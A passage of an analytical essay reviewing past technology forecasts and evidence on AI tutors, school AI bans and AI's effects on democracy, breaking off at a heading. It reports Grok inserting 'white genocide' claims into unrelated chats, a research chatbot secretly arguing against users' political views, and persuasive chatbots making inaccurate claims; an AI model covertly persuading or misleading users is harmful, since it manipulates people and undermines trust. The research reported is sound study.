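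The respondents were volunteers, and the organizers had sought out people with a record of public predictions about the internet, who may have been more enthusiastic than other experts. Many scenarios combined several claims, so a person who accepted only part of a scenario had to agree or disagree with all of it. In 2009 the organizers warned participants that most of the choices would probably be a struggle, and said the written comments mattered more to them than the votes, according to Pew Research Center's *The Impact of the Internet on Institutions in the Future* (2010).

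The organizers also chose which eight topics to revisit and judged the results themselves, without rules set in advance. They called the prediction that work and home life would merge "indisputably true." But the scenario had said that workers would erase the boundary willingly and be better off for it, and in 2020 many had no choice because the pandemic had closed their offices. Most of the nine original forecasters the organizers interviewed looked right in hindsight, which makes the whole group seem more far-sighted than it was.

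### The database nobody has scored

Elon University has a much larger collection that could provide a better test. In 2003 Janna Anderson and 65 undergraduates compiled the database of early internet predictions that includes Rheingold's hopes for electronic democracy. It contains more than 4,200 statements by about a thousand people, made between 1990 and 1995. The team began by searching for what 200 well-known internet figures had said and written, and also recorded predictions by anyone else they came across. Elon acknowledges that Bill Gates and Nicholas Negroponte are slightly over-represented because both wrote whole books of predictions. The statements lean towards the view that the internet would increase civic involvement, but many people doubted it. Richard Sclove, for example, argued in 1995 that virtual communities would be "seriously deficient" as the foundation of a democratic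 society.

Anderson's team did not classify the predictions as right or wrong because it was too early to judge most of them. Researchers could now draw statements at random, hide the forecasters' names, and have independent judges decide which ones are specific enough to score before looking up the outcomes. With 400 scorable statements, the share that came true would usually be within about 5 percentage points of the share among all scorable statements in the database. The database also records each forecaster's background and each statement's topic, so researchers could compare entrepreneurs with scientists, or forecasts about access with forecasts about democracy. They could also report the share of statements too vague to score.

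The political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool had already checked early forecasts about the telephone and found that the best came from people who had considered the market as well as the technology. *Forecasting the Internet* (Book and Frontani, 2002) built on Pool's work, and Anderson's team took some of its categories from that study.

Researchers would have to check where each statement came from. One entry is a 1995 forecast by the consultancy Forrester Research that the internet would have 34.9 million users by 1998. The forecast is easy to score, since the true number was well over 100 million, but Elon University took it from a 1999 article on the five worst internet predictions. Including such entries would create the same problem as using famous quotations, because someone had already picked them for being wrong.

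### From hope to worry

In the summer of 2019, Pew and Elon asked 979 experts whether technology would mostly strengthen or weaken democracy by 2030, according to the Benton Institute's *Many Tech Experts Say Digital Disruption Will Hurt Democracy*. Nearly half expected it to weaken democracy, and only about a third expected the opposite. Gibson wrote that digital technology had gone from "democracy's handmaiden to its scourge" in a remarkably short time. We can't tell from the surveys how much expert opinion changed, because the earlier ones did not ask the same people the same question, and many experts already doubted in 2008 that the internet would make people kinder. The pessimists may turn out to be wrong. The more hopeful experts argued that democracies had overcome such problems before, and some expected AI to help citizens "take back power from the powerful," as Elon University (2020)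 reported.

Elon's recent surveys are mainly about AI. In January 2025 most respondents expected it to bring deep or even dramatic changes in how people think, feel and behave by 2035. For *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age*, Anderson and Rainie (2026) invited more than 4,000 experts the following winter, and 386 responded. Of these, 82% expected AI to play a significantly larger role in people's lives within ten years, and 45% thought people would have little or no resilience to that change. Many also expected people who use AI badly to fall behind those who use it well, which would widen gaps.

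As in 2008, the experts agreed much more about the technology than about how people would fare. A third expected people to be more satisfied than dissatisfied with AI, 31% expected the reverse, and another third expected an even balance. It will be easy enough to find out in 2036 how satisfied people are, but judging whether they proved resilient will be as hard as judging whether the internet had made people smarter by 2020.

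## AI tutors: the forecasts of 2023 and the results so far

Forecasts about AI in schools are easier to check than forecasts about human resilience, because researchers can test pupils. Researchers have already run dozens of trials.

The best-known forecast came from Sal Khan, founder of Khan Academy, a nonprofit that offers free lessons and exercises online. In a 2023 TED talk, he said AI was about to bring "probably the biggest positive transformation that education has ever seen." It would do so by giving "every student on the planet an artificially intelligent but amazing personal tutor," according to WSB-TV's *Khan Academy’s founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*, reprinted from the education site Chalkbeat. OpenAI had given Khan Academy early access to its GPT-4 model, which Khan's staff had used to build Khanmigo, a chatbot that offers hints and questions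 but tries not to reveal answers.

Khan set no date for his tutor, but he predicted that AI would cut 90% of teachers' administrative work by the end of 2024. According to Meyer's *RIP Khanmigo & Edtech Industry Dreams of AI Tutors*, Khan later moved that date to 2034, much as Edison had repeatedly moved his.

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, told an education conference in San Diego in April 2023 that AI would become "as good a tutor as any human ever could." He set a deadline of 18 months, or October 2024, for a smaller claim, that AI would serve as a teacher's aide and give feedback on writing. People often attach that deadline to the tutoring claim instead. The smaller claim has held up fairly well as a forecast of what AI could do. In a November 2026 review of the research at Stanford, Walker, Fesler and colleagues describe a trial with 391 German students in which feedback from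 GPT-4 led to essay revisions about as good as those that followed teachers' feedback.

Google's researchers and the maths platform Eedi ran a trial of Google's model LearnLM as a tutor under human supervision. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports that LearnLM was "at least as effective as guidance from a human tutor" on every learning outcome measured, and suggests that such tutors could support individual students "at scale."

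### Bloom's two sigma

Khan supported his forecast with a 1984 paper by the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom. Bloom reported that the average pupil with a personal tutor did better than about 98% of pupils in an ordinary class, a gain of two standard deviations. The result is known as "two sigma," after the Greek letter that stands for standard deviation. Bloom presented this result as a problem because schools could not afford a tutor for everyone, and a chatbot that costs almost nothing per lesson looks like the solution.

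Bloom took his figures from experiments by two of his doctoral students, who taught children probability or map-making for about three weeks. The tutored children also took regular tests and did extra work on whatever they got wrong until they reached a pass mark of 90%. Another group, taught in a class of about thirty, received similar tests and corrections with a pass mark of 80%, and gained about one standard deviation. Much of the two-sigma gain may therefore have come from the testing and the higher pass mark.

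The tests also covered only the new topic the children had just studied. Gains on such tests can be very large. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), American undergraduates who studied an unfamiliar subject for about half an hour without AI raised their scores on it by 1.02 SD. Scores on a general mathematics test are much harder to raise, because the differences between pupils reflect years of schooling.

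Later studies of human tutoring mostly use longer programmes and broader tests. Contractor and Reyes cite an average gain of 0.29 SD, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to ahead of about 61% of it. This is far below Bloom's figure but about three times the median effect in 747 randomized trials of educational programmes. The education writer Audrey Watters calls Bloom's result "utterly un-replicated" in Second Breakfast's *And I Would Have Gotten Away With It Too*. An AI tutor that matched a good human one would therefore produce a gain of about 0.3 SD, which would be a very good result but smaller than the one Khan described.

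### What AI tutors can do

Gregory Kestin and colleagues at Harvard came closest to the result Khan had promised. In 2023 they gave 194 physics students one lesson in class and another from an AI tutor built on GPT-4, choosing at random which lesson each student took with the AI. Students learned about twice as much from the AI, even though the class included plenty of discussion and problem-solving. But the researchers had built the tutor for those two lessons and supplied it with worked solutions. They also tested the students immediately afterwards, and Harvard physics students are unusually well prepared to learn on their own.

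In 2024 a World Bank team ran a six-week after-school English programme in Nigeria for pupils who were much worse off. Teachers guided them through sessions with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot that then used GPT-4. Pupils gained 0.23 SD in English. The team equated the programme's overall gains with 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling, partly because pupils there learn so little in an ordinary year. The comparison group had no after-school class, so the trial can't separate the chatbot's effect from that of extra lessons with a teacher.

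*Effective and Scalable Math Support* (Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues, 2024) reports a gain of 0.36 SD among pupils in Ghana who spent an hour a week during study hall with Rori, a maths tutor on WhatsApp. Because these pupils got more maths practice than the others, this study also can't show how much of the gain came from the tutor itself.

Google's British trial directly compared AI with human tutors among 165 pupils using Eedi's website. When a pupil made a mistake that suggested a misconception, a chat opened with either a human tutor or the AI model LearnLM. A human tutor checked every message LearnLM wrote before the pupil saw it, and the pupils thought they were talking to a person. The trial is good evidence that AI can write what a tutor would write, but weaker evidence that it can tutor well unsupervised, especially if pupils have to start the chat themselves.

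Walker and colleagues summarize a larger Google trial in Sierra Leone, in which teachers used the company's Gemini chatbot in half of their maths lessons for eight weeks. Pupils worked in pairs towards goals the teacher had set, and discussed the work as a class. The pupils gained 0.26 standard deviations.

AI can also help human tutors. Stanford researchers randomly assigned some of 900 tutors to use Tutor CoPilot, a tool that used GPT-4 to suggest what to say next. The pupils of tutors who had the tool were 4 percentage points more likely to master a lesson's topic, and the least experienced tutors improved most.

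How much a chatbot does for students affects how much they learn. In 2023 Hamsa Bastani and colleagues divided about 1,000 Turkish high-school students into three groups for four maths sessions. One group practised with a plain version of GPT-4, another with a version that gave teachers' hints instead of answers, and the third without AI. The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the hinting version by 127%. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. Students who had used the hinting version did about as well as those who had practised without AI, despite their much higher practice scores.

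| Trial | Model | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | GPT-4 | Practice without AI | Exam scores 17% lower with the plain chatbot, about equal with hints |
| Harvard | GPT-4 | Active class | About twice the gain |
| Tutor CoPilot | GPT-4 | Human tutors without AI | 4 points more topic mastery |
| Nigeria | GPT-4, in Copilot | No after-school class | 0.23 SD in English |
| Britain | LearnLM | Human tutors | At least as good |
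| Sierra Leone | Gemini | Ordinary maths lessons | 0.26 SD in maths |
| Middlebury College | GPT-4o, in ChatGPT | Study without AI | 0.28 SD at once, 0.21 SD a week later |

OpenAI and Google have since released stronger successors to every model in the table. They make fewer mistakes in mathematics and may explain it better, so these trials probably understate how well current AI can tutor, although the newer models are also better at doing students' homework.

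Contractor and Reyes ran the Middlebury trial in the last row, in which 211 students had up to 35 minutes to learn about a topic such as gene editing and write an essay on it. They also combined the results of 14 other experiments and found an average gain of 0.19 SD, with a plausible range of 0.08 to 0.29. This is about two-thirds of the average for human tutoring, though most of the AI studies were much shorter.

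Good evidence is still scarce. Only 52 of the 1,686 papers in Stanford's collection met Walker and colleagues' standard for testing cause and effect. Many of the others did not attempt such a test, but some tried and fell short. Among the 868 newest papers, 201 were randomized trials or similar studies, but only 32 met the standard. Five of those 32 tested student tools in American schools. The team's previous review, in March 2026, found no such studies that met the standard.

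### When AI does the homework

Walker and colleagues concluded that students tend to learn more when they use AI to explain material than when they have it do the work, though neither use helped consistently. In the Middlebury trial, students who had ChatGPT write for them submitted much better essays than students without AI, but they had lost that advantage a week later, when they wrote without it. This comparison is weak because students chose how to use the chatbot, and only about seven used it solely to produce the work.

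*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), a much larger study with similar results, followed 26,811 Chinese secondary pupils for 30 months. After pupils began using AI, they scored 18% higher on homework and finished it 30% faster, but their scores on monthly closed-book exams fell by 20% within six months. Pupils who finished their homework fastest accounted for most of the drop in exam scores. AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users did just as well in the exams.

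Pupils chose when to start using AI, and some may have started because they were already becoming less interested. The size of the loss is therefore less certain than in the Turkish trial.

Another study compared maths word problems, which students can easily paste into a chatbot, with graphing problems, which are harder to paste. According to FutureEd, the share of word problems that students answered correctly on supervised tests fell from about 80% to about 60% after ChatGPT's release, while results on graphing problems did not decline. The true fall may be smaller, because FutureEd also describes it as a 25% reduction in the odds of a correct answer, which would only take the share from 80% to 75%.

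### Who uses them

By April 2026 Khan had become much more cautious. "For a lot of students, it was a non-event," he told Chalkbeat about Khanmigo. "They just didn't use it much." He compared the chatbot to a tutor who waits at the back of a classroom for students to ask for help, which most never do. Kristen DiCerbo, Khan Academy's chief learning officer, said that students "aren't great at asking questions well." A geometry teacher at an Indiana school that adopted Khanmigo early no longer uses it in class. She told Chalkbeat that her students found it frustrating because it sometimes made mistakes but still wouldn't give them the answer.

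Low use also hampered a Stanford study of an AI reading tutor, which tested whether the tutor would be more effective if a person encouraged pupils and helped with technical problems. The supplier recommended at least 30 minutes a week. Pupils in an after-school programme averaged about two minutes on their own and three with help, according to Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026). Younger pupils in another district, who were supposed to use the tutor in class, averaged about five minutes alone and ten with help. Carly Robinson, who led the study, said pupils' use never came close enough to the recommended amount for her team to find out whether the tutor worked.

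In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee over two school years. Pupils who had fallen behind in maths already attended daily remedial sessions, and the researchers randomly chose which grades would spend those sessions on Khan Academy with Khanmigo. This removed most of the usual obstacles to using an AI tutor, since the software was free to the pupils, a teacher was in the room, and the chatbot was one click away.

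Pupils in the chosen grades practised for about 30 minutes a week and gained about 0.06 standard deviations per school year, with a gain of 0.08 in the second year. Earlier research suggests that the same amount of practice on Khan Academy without AI would have produced a similar gain. The trial can't show exactly how much Khanmigo added, because the chosen grades got the exercises and the chatbot together.

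But records of 563 pupils from the second year show that they used Khanmigo little. Although 96% messaged it at least once, the median pupil messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of all messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning, or roughly 23 such messages per pupil over the school year. Most of the rest were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts.

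Khan has replied to both the criticism and the trial. In *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, he denied having said that AI tutoring had failed. He said the first version had not changed learning as much as he had hoped, but had worked as intended for students who engaged with it. Even if he is right, students who choose to talk to a maths tutor are probably more motivated than those who don't, so their progress would not show what Khanmigo could do for the rest.

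Khan thinks a different figure, a gain of 0.14 SD, best summarises the Tennessee trial. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, he describes this as the gain among pupils who stayed in the remedial programme for the whole second year. Oreopoulos and Low did not compare those pupils separately, because pupils left when they improved, which would have biased the comparison. Instead they scaled up the average gain to allow for pupils who had left, assuming that pupils stop benefiting once they leave. If some of the benefit lasts, 0.14 SD is too high. Khan makes a better point about the comparison group, which used other maths software in 14 of the 18 schools. The trial therefore measured what Khan Academy added to the schools' usual methods, including rival products.

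Khan Academy decided in January 2025 to rebuild Khanmigo, more than a year before Khan's remarks, according to its *Built in the Open*. It began giving the new version to all its partner districts in the summer of 2026. The new Khanmigo is part of the exercises and prompts students to explain how they reached an answer, though they can still decline. Like Nicaragua's radio lessons, it does not wait for students to seek help.

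Early evidence on the redesign is mixed. In January 2026, during the Tennessee trial, Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically, and students sent no more messages than before. The full redesign goes much further, but it was released after the trial ended. Khan Academy has also run about 20 product tests, and it reports that telling Khanmigo how a student had done on recent problems made the student about 3% more likely to get the next one right. Such improvements help only students who already use the chatbot.

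More supervision may help students more than a better chatbot would. *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains* (Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, 2026) tested a programme in India that set aside time for Khan Academy in the school week and had staff supervise it. Use rose from 7 to 47 minutes a week, and maths scores rose by almost half a standard deviation in 31 weeks.

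### Who gains

In the Stanford reading study, pupils who logged on were more likely to already be high performers and less likely to need special education. The programmes in Nigeria and Sierra Leone helped stronger pupils most. Pupils in both countries are far worse off than most pupils in Europe or North America, so these programmes could narrow the gap with richer countries and still widen the gap between pupils in the same classroom.

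A trial in Taiwan had the opposite result. All 770 high-school students had the same AI tutor for a Python course, but for some, the software also ordered the practice problems to suit their progress. Those students scored 0.15 SD higher on an exam without AI, and beginners and students at lower-ranked schools gained most. This may be because beginners are the least able to judge what to practise next.

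Schools can also direct a tool to the pupils who need it. Everyone in the Tennessee programme had been behind in maths, so even its small gain should have narrowed the gap with their classmates. The software cost about $15 per pupil per year, because the schools already paid for the sessions and the staff, whereas intensive human tutoring often costs several thousand dollars. With $3,000, a district could tutor one child for a gain of perhaps 0.3 SD, or buy the software for 200 children who would each gain about 0.06 SD. The software produces far more learning in total, but a child who is years behind needs much more than 0.06 SD.

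The harm from AI may be unequal too. In the Chinese study, exam scores fell 24% among younger pupils and 17% among older ones, according to The Decoder, and boys' scores fell slightly more than girls'. Few studies compare rich and poor pupils, and Walker and colleagues found little new evidence on whether AI reduces or reinforces inequality in education.

### The bans in New York and Los Angeles

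In September 2026 the two largest school districts in the United States restricted students' use of generative AI. New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, announced a one-year ban on AI learning tools in elementary and middle schools, arguing that AI companies exist to make a profit (Education Week, 2026). The ban covers about 600,000 students, according to Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026), and high-school students may use AI only for specific purposes. Los Angeles suspended access for all students for the school year while it reviews its safeguards. Before the suspension, students aged 13 or over could use approved tools after a course in digital citizenship, K-12 Dive reports.

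Both districts had blocked ChatGPT before, Los Angeles in December 2022 and New York a month later, but the bans did not last, according to Tech Policy Press. A ban is harder to enforce now because so much ordinary software includes generative AI. Google, for example, puts AI summaries above its search results, and Los Angeles has told students not to interact with them. In *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026), Victor Lee of Stanford says the districts can probably turn off chatbots and essay-writing tools, but teachers will keep finding unexpected cases. Kelly Clancy, a New York parent who campaigns for caution, called it "a lazy argument" to give up on a ban because AI is everywhere. She thinks restrictions can push companies to remove the worst features.

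Khan argues that bans will hurt poorer students most, because better-off families will always find good tutoring at home. The evidence supports his argument only weakly. Pupils who hardly use an AI tutor lose little when their school takes it away, though losing a well-supervised programme would matter more. A school ban also does little to prevent the use that seems most harmful, since pupils can still have a chatbot do their homework at home.

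## AI and civic life: the forecasts and the first experiments

Sal Khan attached few conditions to his promise of an AI tutor for every student. The best-known writers who think AI could strengthen democracy have been more careful, partly because they remember what people once expected of the internet.

### Two hopeful forecasts

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, was confident that AI would transform medicine but much less confident about politics. He saw "no strong reason to believe AI will preferentially or structurally advance democracy." He recalled that American policymakers had expected trade to liberalize China, and he thought the internet might favour authoritarian governments.

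Amodei's hopeful forecast therefore depends on democracies controlling the most powerful AI. If they do, he wrote, AI may favour democracy everywhere, for example by giving dissidents an expert adviser that dictators can't block. Getting past censorship matters because mobile internet left people's opinion of their government unchanged in heavily censored countries. Within democracies, he hoped that AI would make courts more impartial, help citizens find compromises, and help each person obtain "everything you're legally entitled to" from the government. Helping people obtain their entitlements would democratize in the strict sense if it helped most where public services are worst. He called these ideas vague and said they might be "unrealistically utopian."

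Amodei's timetable was five to ten years after the arrival of AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, which he thought could come as early as 2026. The earliest deadline is therefore between 2031 and 2036. Even then, the forecast will be hard to score, because its defenders could say that democracies had failed to do their part.

The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders expect AI to make civil servants more effective and, over time, "democracy more responsive to its constituents," according to a *Review of Rewiring Democracy* (2025). They add that officials must make sure the gains serve the public. In *Rewiring Democracy*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) explain how to use AI to "distribute rather than concentrate power." They point out that AI already helps to write laws and interpret legal language. Next Big Idea Club's *Democracy 2.0* summarizes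 their view that choices made today will determine whether AI oppresses or empowers people. Sanders told a Data & Society (2025) event that reforming AI would partly mean working through government. The book is more useful as advice than as a forecast, because a prediction that AI will either oppress or empower people would be hard to prove wrong.

### A warning

Amodei also wrote one of the most serious warnings, *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 38-page sequel that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) previewed that January. It argues that humanity will soon have "almost unimaginable power" and may lack the political maturity to use it. Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and informers willing to carry out their orders, which limited how brutal they could be. Amodei feared that autonomous weapons and AI surveillance would remove that limit. He also feared propaganda from AI systems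 that get to know people over months or years and gradually change their beliefs. He counted AI companies among those that could abuse this power, since they are in daily contact with millions of users. This forecast is also conditional, because he thought laws and limits on selling advanced chips to autocracies could prevent the worst.

The warning is mainly about control, and there has already been a crude example. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Users noticed quickly. A company trying to influence people would presumably be subtler, and researchers have since tested whether subtler influence would work.

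### The Habermas Machine

Most experiments on AI and civic life are short and measure only effect. One of the largest tested whether AI can help people find common ground, as Amodei hoped. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe a system that they built at Google DeepMind and named the Habermas Machine. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas had argued that people who deliberate rationally under ideal conditions will reach agreement. The system works with small groups, usually of five people, and takes about 15 minutes per question:

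1. Each person privately writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements. A second model uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts.
3. The system combines the predicted rankings, as in a ranked-choice election, and shows the group the leading drafts. The members then rank these themselves.
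4. Each person privately criticizes the winning statement. The system uses the criticisms to draft new statements, and the group ranks those.
5. Each person chooses between the original winner and the revised one.

The experiments involved 5,734 British adults. In one experiment, a member of each group acted as mediator and could earn a bonus for writing a statement the others preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The mediators were amateurs with some training, so the result doesn't show that the machine would beat a professional.

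Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the difference between the percentages of a group on each side of a question. A group of five that splits four to one scores 60 points (80 − 20), and one that splits three to two scores 20. Groups scored about 8 points higher on average after using the machine. When one person in a three-to-two group joins the majority, the score rises by 40 points, so the average gain equals one such switch for every five groups. In the first of three sets of groups, the share that agreed unanimously rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

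People who only read and rated each other's opinions did not move closer to agreement, so the mediation seems to have helped. It may not matter much whether the mediator is a machine, because opinions also converged when the group preferred the human's statement. The machine's clearest advantage is speed, since it wrote a statement in seconds while the human mediators took several minutes.

A system that looks for agreement could ignore minorities. Minority opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, the same as their share of the group, and 0.36 in the revised ones. But the participants shifted more often towards the majority.

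In a final test, 200 people chosen to represent the British population met online for three one-hour sessions. Opinion moved in a consistent direction on five of nine questions. For example, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. The researchers asked for opinions immediately before and after the discussions, so the experiment doesn't show how long the changes last. Participants also heard no expert testimony, and the machine can't check facts, so a group could agree on something false.

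*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes an argument by Volpe that a system built to maximize consensus may conflict with deliberation, in which people should be free to keep disagreeing. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group can endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly.

### Who would take part

In a later paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, members of the same team (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) address a problem that the political scientist James Fishkin described. It is hard to involve many people, give them an equal voice and have them think carefully, all at once. They cite a public consultation that took 20 years and helped to produce fairer rules for allocating donated kidneys in the United States. They think AI could make such consultations much faster and larger. The experiments used groups of about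 five, but a newer model could read a thousand opinions at once.

*Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI mediators do not reduce the reading and writing that participants have to do. If each person spent 15 minutes on a question, 10,000 people would spend a combined 2,500 hours on it, however quickly the AI wrote its statements.

Many people may also not want an AI mediator. Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch asked 1,850 Germans about several ways of using AI in public discussions. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that people were less willing to join a discussion if AI helped to run it, especially if they distrusted AI. This is evidence about uptake and, to some extent, distribution, because an AI-run consultation could under-represent sceptics. But the participants were reacting to descriptions and had not tried a working system.

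Governments have mostly begun with a simpler task, sorting the responses to ordinary consultations. In 2025 the British government tried a tool called Consult on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. Officials reported that it found nearly the same themes as they did. The tool could save a lot of staff time, but the trial doesn't show that more people will respond or that ministers will give them more attention.

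### How well chatbots persuade

Chatbots that try to change minds have larger effects than the Habermas Machine. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. Under typical conditions, the conversations moved people's agreement with a policy by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, for example from 50 to 59.4. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

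Tailoring arguments to each person, which many people fear will make AI persuasive, added only about 0.4 points. Telling chatbots to concentrate on facts and evidence made more difference. Those chatbots moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for those told only to be as persuasive as possible. Persuading people with facts is closer to the reasoned politics that Harbord expected from radio, but many of the chatbots' claims were inaccurate. When GPT-4o concentrated on facts, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78% to 62%. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move opinion by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

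The false claims do not seem to persuade people. Telling one model to make up information produced slightly more inaccurate claims but did not make it more persuasive. More likely, a chatbot that makes many claims in a few minutes both persuades more people and makes more mistakes.

Opinions about presidential candidates are harder to move. Hause Lin and colleagues had 2,306 Americans talk to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and that about a third of the effect remained a month later. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect," though larger than the effect of typical campaign advertisements. In the United States, Canada and Poland, chatbots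 that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. Vargiu and Nai suggest that this reflects imbalances in the information the models contain.

AI can also persuade better than experts can, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The AI's advantage was somewhat larger among people who knew little about the issue, one of the few findings on how AI's effects are distributed. The researchers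 also warn that campaigns with the best AI could defeat rivals who have better arguments, so control of the technology may matter more as it improves.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In all of these persuasion experiments, the researchers arranged the conversations. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people choose what to talk about. They built a chatbot, and 3,160 American voters who had used it for four weeks took part in the trial. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot secretly argued against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other users had an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

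Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, which is too small to distinguish from chance. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations. In a hypothetical referendum, these would be shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points.

Low exposure explains part of the difference. After five weeks, only a third of the users in the hidden-persuasion group had seen the chatbot mention basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the site, but by the end 40% of the group had still not seen a mention. Being in the group raised the share of people who saw at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points, so the effect on people who saw an argument because they were in the group was about 0.07 SD (0.034 ÷ 0.51), still a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The hidden arguments were probably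 also too short, with a median of 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

Even these brief arguments had a downside for the chatbot's owner, because users in the hidden-persuasion group were more likely to find the chatbot biased and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They didn't use it less during the trial, but they were paid to have at least ten conversations a week.

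This trial is the best evidence so far on uptake. It also bears on control, because it suggests that a company can't easily change many minds just by slipping a few sentences into ordinary conversations. But a company could also train its model to persuade, which the researchers did not try, or have it argue about many issues for years. Like the experiments that changed people's Facebook feeds, the trial can't show what would happen if everyone's chatbot did the same. Velez and colleagues add that even a small effect could matter in a close election. They think outside auditors could catch hidden persuasion, because it has to appear in the chatbot's answers.

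### Asking a chatbot how to vote

NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) reported that some voters in the 2026 American midterm elections asked chatbots to research their ballots or help choose candidates. Anthropic analysed 250,000 American conversations with its chatbot Claude in late September. About 0.5% concerned elections or voting, and in 0.01% the user asked for a voting recommendation.

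These low figures don't necessarily mean that few voters used chatbots this way. If someone has 200 conversations with a chatbot in the months before an election and asks about the ballot once, only 0.5% of the conversations are about voting. In a survey that Lennart Luettgau and colleagues published in 2025, 13% of eligible British voters said they had used AI to look for information relevant to their vote in the 2024 general election.

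Luettgau's team also ran randomized trials with 2,858 people and found that talking to a chatbot improved political knowledge about as much as searching the internet did. It is encouraging that the chatbots did not leave people more misinformed, but the result also suggests that replacing a search engine with a chatbot may not make voters much better informed.

The trials covered political issues, but voters also need practical information. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported the day before the midterms that chatbots were getting facts about voting wrong and recommending candidates. A voter who gets a misleading summary of a tax policy may hear a better one before election day, but a voter who gets the wrong registration deadline may be unable to vote.

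## Why the broad forecasts failed and some projects worked

On access, uptake, effect, distribution and control, the historical cases compare as follows:

| Case | Access | Uptake | Effect | Distribution | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film in American schools, to 1943 | Low, then moderate | Low, as a supplement | Some learning, poorly measured | City schools had more projectors | Film industry, which preferred entertainment |
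| American university courses by radio | High | Very low | Unmeasured | Mostly unknown | Mainly commercial stations |
| Wisconsin School of the Air | High | Nearly a third of younger pupils | Unmeasured | Unknown | State university |
| Nicaraguan radio mathematics | High in trial classes | High | More than 1 SD | Narrowed rural–urban gap | Aid agency and local educators |
| Hagerstown television | Every school in the county | Small part of the day | Good by the county's own account | Unknown | Local school system |
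| Airborne television (MPATI) | Parts of six states | Too few schools joined | Unmeasured | Unknown | Ford Foundation, then member schools |
| American Samoa | Most pupils | High, then falling | Unclear | Unknown | Territorial government |
| Sesame Street | About two-thirds of homes with a television | About a third of young children | Fewer children behind at school | Possibly narrowed a gap | Nonprofit with public money |
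| Telesecundaria | New schools in villages | High | More schooling, higher pay | Narrowed gaps | Mexican government |
| Laptops in rural Peru | High | High, but little for lessons | None on test scores | No sign of a narrower gap | Peruvian government |
| Harvard and MIT's online courses | Anyone with internet | Very low | Mostly unmeasured | Certificates shifted towards rich countries | Universities, then paying customers |
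| Georgia Tech's online master's | Graduates only | More than 10,000 degrees | More people studying | Working graduates gained | University, funded by tuition |
| American radio in the 1930s | High by 1940 | High | More relief money, higher turnout | Rural counties gained, places with few radios lost | Commercial stations |
| Father Coughlin's broadcasts | High | 30 million listeners a week | Fewer votes for Roosevelt | Weaker where more people could read | Stations that sold him time |
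| German radio from 1929 | Wide but uneven | Not measured directly | Cut the Nazi vote, then raised it | Jews suffered most | Government |
| Southern stations for black listeners | Depended on terrain | Not measured directly | More black voters registered | Narrowed a gap | Individual stations |
| American television and voting | High by the 1960s | High, mostly for entertainment | Lower turnout | Spanish-language news helped Hispanic voters | Networks and advertisers |
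| Internet and social media | Most people | High, but little for politics | More participation, less trust | A few voices get most attention | Platforms and some censors |

There is good evidence that a gap narrowed in Nicaragua, in Mexico and among black voters in the South. The evidence for Sesame Street and 1930s radio is more mixed. Several of the other projects may have taught people a good deal, but nobody measured their effects properly. None of the common explanations for the disappointments fits every case.

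### Access without uptake

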